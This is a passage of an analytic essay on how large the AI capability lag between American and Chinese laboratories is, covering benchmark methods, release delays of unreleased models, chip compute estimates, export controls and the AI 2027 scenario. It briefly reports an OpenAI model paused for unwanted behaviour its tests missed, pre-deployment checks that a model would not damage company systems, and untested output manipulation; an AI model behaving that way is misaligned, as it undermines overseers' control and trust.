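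UK AISI is more cautious about its own result because it used far fewer long simulations than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the particular hacking skill needed for the next step, or it may have a general weakness in carrying out long plans.

### Token budgets and reasoning effort

A model's score also depends on how much it may read and write during a task, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could solve half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours.

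For models released since 2024, this task length has doubled every 5.7 months. At that pace, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours takes about ten months, which is longer than most estimates of China's entire lag. Some of the gain may have come from a second try rather than a larger budget. But two testers could still reach very different conclusions about the same model if one allowed it much less text.

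Giving every model the same budget can still put some at a disadvantage. CAISI counts output tokens in full but input tokens at a large discount, so a model that reasons at length uses up its budget sooner. K3 uses more text than its rivals to reach an answer, so a limit could cut off more of its attempts. Moonshot ran all its own K3 tests at maximum effort, so its scores show the most the model can do, but not the performance most customers would be willing to pay for.

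Testing the models on equal budgets would give yet another result. UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, V4 Pro could make about 70 attempts. The extra attempts would help a lot on tasks where a program can check whether an attempt has worked, and much less where a person has to judge each answer.

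### Setups that hold open-weight models back

Whoever runs an open-weight model has to choose the hardware, software and numerical precision, and a small mistake can lower its scores without anyone noticing. Testers with private questions often rent the model from an outside host that promises not to store the questions. METR, Epoch AI and *How far behind are open models?* all do this. If the host runs the model badly, the lag will look longer, especially on private tests. This is another reason to doubt that contamination explains the whole difference between private and public results.

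CAISI avoided outside hosts by running GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, in a reduced-precision version that Z.ai also seems to serve to customers. It couldn't do this with K3 because Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights. UK AISI acknowledges that its study of open-weight models probably underestimated them slightly, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

Testers can score the same answers differently. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a score of 63 per cent and GPT-5.5 a score of 79 per cent. The official results were about 69 and 85, according to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*. CAISI averages the scores across tasks, which differs from the official method. Models can still be compared if all the scores come from CAISI, where V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 17 points. Comparing CAISI's score for V4 Pro with the official score for Opus 4.6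 would give a gap of 23 points.

### Objections to CAISI's results

CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro lags by eight months is the main evidence for a long lag, so its methods matter more than those of most other tests. One objection is that outsiders can't inspect some of the tasks. PortBench has a large effect on the software results, but CAISI had not yet released a detailed description of it when it published the evaluation in May. Publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, but CAISI could show them privately to an independent reviewer.

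The choice and weighting of subjects also affect the result. The nine published scores for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 give a rough idea of how much:

| Way of averaging the nine scores | V4 Pro's average score gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Each of the five domains counts equally | 20 points |
| Each benchmark counts equally | 14 points |
| Each domain counts equally, without cybersecurity and abstract reasoning | 9 points |

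CAISI fits a statistical model instead of averaging percentages, so these figures can't be converted into a gap in months. But they show that V4 Pro looks much closer to GPT-5.5 if the evaluator cares mostly about mathematics, science and software. CAISI's five domains also leave out office work and vision, where Chinese developers have published good results. Cybersecurity is a sensible priority for a government worried about national security, but a company choosing a model for its accounts department would weight the tests differently.

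CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China. When it published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Even if every score were accurate, officials could influence the overall picture by deciding what to publish. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI was no longer publishing results on models' ability to manipulate their outputs. The complaint is not about the capability lag, but it shows that CAISI may have findings on a question even when it publishes none.

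CAISI has good answers to some of these criticisms. It committed to its set of benchmarks before testing V4 Pro, and it reproduced the developers' own scores for both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which makes a careless setup unlikely. It has also published its formula and domain weights, though outsiders still need the task-by-task results to repeat the calculation.

Other testers' results are the best evidence for CAISI's findings. UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on its own set of short hacking tasks, as CAISI did on its cyber scale. UK AISI works closely with CAISI and belongs to an allied government, so the two aren't fully independent. But V4 Pro has a similar lag on the general index from Epoch AI, a private research group. So CAISI's result for V4 Pro looks sound, even if it overstates the lag of China as a whole.

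### Errors and real unevenness

Some of these disagreements come from errors that a careful reader can correct, such as treating a score gap as a lag, comparing a developer's own score with an independent one, or mixing results from different scoring rules. Errors from contamination and faulty hosting are harder to correct because outsiders rarely know how large they are. Results from different token budgets can all be right, as long as the tester states the budget.

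The measured lag often differs between subjects even when the same organisation does the testing. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag behind closed models averaged four months on its general index in the first five months of 2026. In September it was about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, and in October it was six to seven months in cybersecurity. The dates and models differ, so some of the variation may come from the timing of releases. UK AISI's results don't have that problem, because they show different lags on short and long tasks for the same model in the same study.

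K3 is the clearest case of a model with really uneven abilities. It came second in the world on AA-Briefcase, the private test of office work, but did badly on ExploitBench, which anyone can download. If contamination explained the difference, K3 would have done better on ExploitBench, because those questions could have been in its training data.

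## Models that have not been released

Even a perfectly fair test can misstate how far apart American and Chinese laboratories are, because a release date shows when customers got a model, not when its developer did. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 May. A Chinese laboratory finishes an equally capable model on 1 October and releases it on 1 November. The public sees a lag of six months, from May to November, but the laboratories are nine months apart, from January to October. The American company held its model back for four months and the Chinese company for one, and 6 + 4 − 1 = 9. In general:

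lag between laboratories = public lag + American release delay − Chinese release delay

The correction can also shrink the lag. If the American company waits one month to release its model and the Chinese company waits three, a public lag of six months means the laboratories are four months apart (6 + 1 − 3). If both wait equally long, no correction is needed.

A change in how long companies wait to release their models can look like a change in the two countries' relative progress. If American companies start waiting four months instead of one, the lag between public models falls by three months without any Chinese laboratory working faster.

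Some models are never released. *Model access for third parties* treats non-release, late release and safeguards as three separate problems. Safeguards are separate because a company can release a model but block some of its abilities. For a model that stays private, the delay in the formula has to run until an American company releases one at least as good.

### How long American companies hold models back

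Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented delay. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which covers its abilities and safety tests, says that staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's systems, a precaution it had not taken with earlier models. The public learned of the model on 26 March through an accidental data leak, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.

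On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model, for cybersecurity work only. The model could by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. The company's formal safety policy did not require the restriction.

The general public got a comparable model on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. This was Claude Fable 5, which shares its weights with the restricted Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and in Anthropic's apps the older Opus 4.8 takes over when a request triggers them, so Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to an archive page,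 Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, which gives no date for their return.

OpenAI publishes fewer dates. On 20 July, it wrote that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It said it had announced the result about two months earlier. The company later paused internal use of the model because of unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. The result shows that OpenAI had a strong private model by May. It is weak evidence of a general lead, because OpenAI designed the model to work by itself for very long periods and one proof can't show how well it would do on other tasks.

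Anthropic also has a private model, Model 2, which it told Axios was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August risk report, puts Model 2 only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't train it in a wide range of skills. A hidden lead can therefore be a month or much more, depending on the kind of work.

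The known dates for recent American models are:

| Model | In use or testing by | Release in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Partners on 7 April; comparable public model on 9 June | 42 days to partners, 105 to the public |
| OpenAI's mathematical model | About 20 May 2026 | Still internal on 20 July | At least two months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 9 July | At least 13 days |
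| Anthropic's Model 2 | 15 July 2026 | None planned | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Unknown, but not before June 2026 | 1 September | Three months at most |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Selected organisations on 3 September | Unknown |

The date for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, in which the testing group METR lists an evaluation of the model on 26 June. The limit for Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which gives a knowledge cutoff of June.

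The partner-only stage can be much shorter than it was for Mythos Preview. OpenAI promised GPT-6 Astra to paying users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's own staff may also have to wait, because the company must now complete an alignment evaluation before internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

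These delays range from about two weeks to three and a half months, so the four months in the example above is high for a single model. The longest delay, 105 days, was for a model that Anthropic considered unusually dangerous, so adding it to every estimate of China's lag would be a mistake.

### Pauses in training

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, Constellation Research reported in *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks,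 according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

A pause in training can shrink an American company's real lead over a Chinese rival that keeps working, because the company gets its model later. A delayed release, which is easy to confuse with a pause, does not have this effect because the company already has the model.

### What the delay adds to China's lag

Mythos Preview's dates allow the formula to be applied to real models. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3's public lag was 133 days, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro's release on 5 March. Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview, a more capable model than K3, nine days before that release. If the early version was already as good as K3, the first American laboratory to reach K3's level did so at least 142 days before K3's launch, which makes the lag 4.7 months instead of 4.4. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since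 OpenAI must have had GPT-5.4 Pro for a while before releasing it.

The delay matters more at Mythos Preview's level of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index 136 days after Fable 5's release. Adding Anthropic's 105-day delay makes the gap 241 days, or nearly eight months. This assumes that Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are equally capable, which scaling01's estimates roughly support, and that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready. If Moonshot held the model for a month, the gap was about seven months.

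So the same correction adds about nine days in one case and three and a half months in the other. Using a single hold-back period for all American models would hide this difference.

In an essay, scaling01 goes further and suggests that K3 only appeared to catch up because American companies were withholding their best models. That could explain K3's third place in the world rankings, but not its public lag of 4.4 months, which doesn't depend on how good the newest American models are.

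### What is known about unreleased Chinese models

No date comparable to Anthropic's 24 February is available for a leading Chinese model, so the Chinese delay in the formula is mostly guesswork. Observers usually assume it is short. scaling01 thinks Chinese laboratories do much less safety testing before release, and companies that need customers and investors have reason to release their models soon. But public AI services in China must register with the internet regulator, which can delay a launch.

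Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro 11 and 12 days after launch, but those delays don't belong in the formula, because customers could already use both models. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max also counts towards China's public frontier, even though it is closed. Under DeepSeek's new restrictions on releasing the weights of its most capable models, those models could still count if the company continues to sell access to them. If it kept them for its own staff instead, public comparisons would start to overstate China's lag.

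Some people think China already has stronger systems out of public view. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief (2026) that China "operates models that are not publicly available". He named no model and gave no test result or date. In support, he said that Alibaba and Tencent work under close government oversight and have legal obligations to the state. This makes early government access to a private model plausible, but it isn't evidence that a better model exists. Perez concluded only that the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest.

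The evidence about the military is no stronger. In an analysis cited by The Cipher Brief, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says DeepSeek has become part of the Chinese military's efforts to modernise its health care. An army could adapt a DeepSeek model for its hospitals and keep the result secret, but that model wouldn't have to be better overall than the public one. If anything, the military's use of a commercial developer is slight evidence that it didn't have something much better of its own for this job.

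In October, DeepSeek researchers put the lag at three to six months. This is slight evidence that DeepSeek did not have a much stronger private model, since its researchers presumably knew what was in development and should have given a lower number if it had one. But they may have been comparing only released models, and they could not see what Moonshot or Alibaba had.

### Three comparisons under one name

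People use "the gap" to mean the distance between the best public models, between the best open-weight and closed models, or between the best models inside laboratories. The Cipher Brief, for instance, puts open-weight Chinese models three to six months behind and then presents Epoch's seven months as a broader estimate of the same gap, although Epoch's figure also covers closed Chinese models.

The best-known estimates compare the following models:

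| Estimate | Models ahead | Models behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's average since 2023: 7 months | Public American | Public Chinese, open or closed |
| Epoch AI's average for January to May 2026: 4 months | Public closed | Open-weight, from any country |
| Raschka on Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days | Public closed | Open-weight |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2: 6 months | American, including Mythos Preview | Chinese open-weight |
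| scaling01's forecast: 8.6 to 11 months | Mythos Preview, from its partner release | Future public Chinese |
| DeepSeek researchers: 3 to 6 months | American, probably public | Chinese, possibly including DeepSeek's private models |

None of these sources compares the best models inside US and Chinese laboratories. CAISI comes closest on the American side, because it tested Mythos Preview while the public couldn't use it. But its six-month figure for GLM-5.2 comes from matching it with GPT-5.2, a public model.

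Demis Hassabis's estimate of six months is hard to place in the table, because he didn't say which comparison he meant.

The distinction also affects claims about trends. SemiAnalysis finds that with each generation of AI, open-weight models have matched the first closed model in half the time it took in the generation before. The natural explanation is that open-weight developers are getting faster. Even if they were not, the time from the closed model's release to the first open-weight match would shrink if companies now keep the first model of a generation private for longer.

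### Whether outsiders can check an internal lead

A company that is raising money or lobbying for export controls has reasons to exaggerate how far ahead its unreleased models are. Such claims were hard to check when only employees could use the models, but outside organisations now test some of them.

Mythos Preview is the clearest case. Anthropic gave it to several outside groups, including government bodies, and CAISI published its own scores in July. The model beat GPT-5.5, the strongest public OpenAI model in that comparison, on five of nine tests and lost on the other four. Its largest lead was on ExploitBench, 57 per cent to 41. GPT-5.5 led 70 per cent to 66 on another set of hacking exercises. Most of the differences in science and mathematics were small.

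These results confirm that Anthropic had a model that was exceptionally good at writing exploits. They are weaker evidence of a large hidden lead in other areas, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly only 16 days after Mythos Preview went to partners.

METR and UK AISI have also tested Anthropic's later models. METR's findings matched the company's view that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers at AI research. This helps guard against exaggerating the models' abilities, but they could still be months ahead of their Chinese rivals.

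Testing an unreleased model is harder than testing a public one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR could add its own measurements and what it had learned from the model's public use. Outsiders have no public use to learn from for a model like Model 2. Anthropic also says it is less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

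The formula needs the date when a laboratory first had a model of a given ability, which outside testers rarely publish. An evaluation such as METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the model existed by a certain day, so it gives only a minimum delay. Developers could fix this by publishing the date of first internal use with every release, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

There is not even a minimum estimate for Chinese laboratories' unreleased models. METR lists its evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developers, and its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models, all from 2025, as "No company involvement". METR does such independent evaluations after a model's release, so they can't show what the company had still not released.

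## Computing power, and whether pooling it would close the gap

Outsiders can't see Chinese laboratories' private models, but they can estimate how many chips China has from sales figures, customs records and court cases. These estimates put China's share of the world's AI compute at about a tenth and the United States' share at about seven-tenths. Many companies share China's tenth, so Beijing could give one laboratory far more compute by merging several. A simple formula suggests that merging three equal laboratories would cut China's lag by about eight months, but it omits several factors that would probably make the reduction smaller.

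### How much compute China has

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or software quality, so it tends to make Chinese chips look better than they are.

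By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That estimate is based on sales by Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

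Some of Huawei's chips use foreign-made parts. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei through a front company. RAND estimated that they were equivalent to about 1 million H100s. Huawei also stockpiled foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei used much of its foreign stock in 2025 and would use the rest in 2026.

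Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts chip smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. Both methods depend on rough guesses. The first, for example, assumes that anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of smuggling is detected.

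Renting is the hardest part to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure.

| China's compute at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | About 1.2 million | Implied by Epoch's statement that 300,000 is roughly a quarter of it |
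| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Total inside China | About 1.9 million | 1.5 to 2.8 million, counting only the uncertainty about smuggling |
| Rented abroad | Unknown | Between 670,000 and 9 million |

The total inside China is about 9 per cent of the chips sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that, since 2022, about 10 per cent of AI compute has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States. Older estimates of China's share were slightly higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* found 15 per cent of the computing power in its dataset in China and 75 per cent in the United States, while RAND's figures were 12 and 77 per cent.

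China's share will probably keep falling if it has to rely on its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia ships 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, also can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the best Ascend chip of 2026 is about half as fast as an H100.

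### How American laboratories divide their compute

China's leading laboratories compete with individual American companies, so the national totals overstate the compute that any one rival has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five American laboratories were using in December 2025:

| Laboratory | Median estimate, millions of H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
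|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The OpenAI figure has the firmest basis because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts power into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix for each year and the power each type of chip needs. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

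Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of all the chips sold. OpenAI alone had nearly as much compute as all of China, not counting what Chinese companies rented abroad. A merged Chinese project could therefore have roughly matched OpenAI's compute on paper at the end of 2025, but only by using every AI chip in the country, including those that run shopping sites and video apps.

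Even pooling all its compute probably won't be enough for China to match OpenAI by the end of 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple again during the year, to about 7 million. China would have about 3.2 million if it added Huawei's expected output and smuggled as much as in 2025.

### What American export controls restrict

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by making slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers, and Washington tightened the limits a year later. In November 2023 it also began requiring licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. That requirement is still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, which describes official guidance from May 2026.

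US policy on weaker chips has changed several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports. In December, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

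The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, put its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) into effect on 15 January. Officials now judge applications to sell the H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, where they used to refuse almost all of them. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test the exports. Shipments of any product to China can't exceed half of that product's shipments to American users.

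The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that he had meanwhile been pressing his staff to approve sales faster. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each reportedly has a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the two allowances together equal about a tenth of the compute inside China at the end of 2025.

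The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad is stricter than its threshold of about 750 H100s might suggest. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as one if they share work and data over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several linked buildings. The rule also applies to chips bought for another purpose if the operator later gives Chinese customers access to them. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (CyberScoop, 2026) gives the rule's stated aim as making it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips.

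As of late 2026, the main restrictions are:

| Chips or service | American policy |
|---|---|
| Chips more powerful than the H200, for users in China | Officials presume that they will refuse a licence |
| H200s and weaker restricted chips, for users in China | Officials decide case by case, with a cap on volume |
| Advanced chips for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | The seller needs a licence |
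| Large-scale rental to Chinese companies in any country | The supplier needs a licence to provide chips for it |
| Advanced chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | The seller needs a licence, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned users |

### How a compute shortfall becomes a lag

A laboratory with fewer chips can still build a given model if it waits until it has enough of them. Suppose that the leading American laboratory's training compute grows g-fold every year, and that its Chinese rival always has 1/k as much. The rival reaches today's American level once growth has made up the factor k. If that takes L years, then gᴸ = k, and so:

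L = ln k / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For illustration, suppose k and g are both 5. The lag is then one year, because the rival's compute grows fivefold in a year. If three equal Chinese laboratories pool their chips, the shortfall drops from 5 to 5/3, or about 1.67, and the lag falls to ln 1.67 / ln 5 = 0.32 years, or just under four months.

The value of 5 for g is at the high end of the evidence. Epoch AI puts the growth of frontier training compute at four to five times a year, though data on closed models are scarce after early 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives 4.1 times a year since 2010. Slower growth makes the same shortfall cost more time, as these illustrative lags show:

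| Shortfall | g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10, one laboratory | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| k = 10, three pooled | 16 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| k = 5, one laboratory | 21 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| k = 5, three pooled | 7 months | 4 months | 4 months |

American laboratories have been taking a growing share of the world's chips, which they can't do forever. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the leaders' growth slowed to that rate and China kept the same proportional shortfall, its lag would get longer, because growing by the same multiple would take more time.

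At g = 5, pooling three equal laboratories saves about eight months, whatever the original shortfall. It saves less if the laboratories are unequal. If the best laboratory already has half of the group's chips, merging only doubles its compute and saves about five months.

The formula also assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If American compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese compute fourfold, the lag would increase by about 1.7 months every year. A merger would then shorten China's lag once, by eight months, and its slower growth would cancel that gain in about five years.

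### What the formula leaves out

Kimi K3 shows that compute can't be the whole explanation. It lagged by 4.4 months on Epoch's capabilities index. With g = 5, the formula gives that lag only if k is about 1.8, so Moonshot would have needed more than half as much compute as its American rival. If the rival had OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Moonshot would have needed nearly a million, or about half of all the compute in China. That is hard to believe, because Moonshot is a start-up that shares the country's chips with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, even if it also rents some abroad.

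More efficient methods probably explain part of this. Suppose, again for illustration, that better algorithms triple each year what a chip can achieve, and that both countries have them. Usable compute then grows 15-fold a year instead of fivefold. A fivefold shortfall in compute becomes a lag of about seven months instead of 12, and pooling three laboratories shortens the lag by five months instead of eight. Chinese laboratories would gain less if American companies kept their best methods secret.

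Copying and distillation can shorten the lag further, because a laboratory can learn from a finished American model without repeating all the experiments behind it. DeepSeek's researchers implied that distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months. A merged laboratory might distil a little more efficiently, but tripling its chips wouldn't triple what it could learn from American models.

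Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to run models for customers. A Chinese project with no customers could put all its chips into research and training. With half of the compute inside China, about 930,000 H100-equivalents, it would have had slightly more for this work than OpenAI did at the end of 2025. This is the best case for pooling, but a laboratory that gave up its customers would have less money for the next generation of chips. China's six leading AI companies already earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

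Merging teams would also take time, because researchers would have to agree on one design, move their data and rewrite their software. If this delayed progress by six months, it would cancel most of the eight months that pooling saves in the example.

Pooling China's chips would also be difficult because they are spread across many sites, and training a large model requires tens of thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. The national computing network can't yet move jobs freely between owners. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

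A merged project would also have to combine Nvidia and Huawei chips, which use different software. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, developers of Chinese chips have produced buggy and poorly documented tools, so Chinese laboratories prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Huawei is more competitive at linking chips. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, and the larger number partly makes up for the weakness of each chip.

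Finally, the United States could respond by merging its own laboratories. The five in the table together had about 3.3 times as much compute as all of China. With g = 5, China would lag the merged laboratories by about nine months, even if Beijing pooled every chip in the country.

### The merger in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its account of mid-2026, China's best laboratory, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American one, OpenBrain. China's leader decides to nationalise AI research. Companies start by sharing information, and over the following year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent, pooling their algorithms, data and chips. The government sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure housing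 for the researchers.

The scenario was fairly accurate about China's starting position in 2026 but wrong, so far, about the merger:

| | *AI 2027*'s account of mid-2026 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag | About six months | Six months for GLM-5.2 and 4.4 for Kimi K3, by different methods |
| China's share of AI compute | About 12 per cent | About 10 per cent |
| Chinese-made chips | About three years behind | Three to four years behind |
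| Share of China's compute in one group | Almost 50 per cent | No known merger |
| New chips going to the zone | More than 80 per cent | No such zone known |

The compute figures in the right-hand column come from Epoch AI and cover chips inside China. The scenario's 12 per cent may cover a slightly different set of chips. The scenario also predicted that all this would come with a political decision by Beijing. Despite the state's stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot, there is no public sign that Beijing has made that decision.

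Even in the scenario, pooling isn't enough. China remains behind in algorithms, and its intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's model. In early 2027 they steal a newer one. The formula also suggests that a merger would not have been enough. A merged laboratory with half of China's actual compute at the end of 2025 would have had a shortfall of about 1.9 and a lag of nearly five months if it had used the same share of its compute as OpenAI to serve customers. Moonshot achieved about the same lag without a merger.

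In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic complained that the scenario's compute forecast almost ignored Chinese chip production. Another participant, who wrote as one of the scenario's authors, replied that CloudMatrix was about half as cost-efficient as American systems and that American companies were investing four to five times as much. Huawei's output in 2026 supports this reply for now. But the author also gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China may have its own advanced chipmaking machines and American data centres may run short of electricity.

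### Did new Nvidia chips widen the gap?

RAND predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that export controls might "bite harder" later, as training needed ever larger clusters. In its example, matching 100,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell-generation B200 chips might take China 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, along with more electricity and more complicated engineering.

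Neither part of the prediction has come true on Epoch's capabilities index. Chinese models were still about seven months behind at the end of 2025, when RAND had expected parity, and the lag then shrank to four or five months by mid-2026. SemiAnalysis made a similar mistake when it said Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the frontier, about a week before Kimi K3 came out.

The forecasts were right about chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners "dominant" in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but put their AI models "at parity" with China's. "At parity" overstates China's position, given the lags above, but the contrast between chips and models is real, and RAND's explanation for it still holds up. A country with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, although it can't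 make as many different products or sell them as widely. China's chip shortage may therefore limit how many people can use its models long before it stops a company from training a good one.

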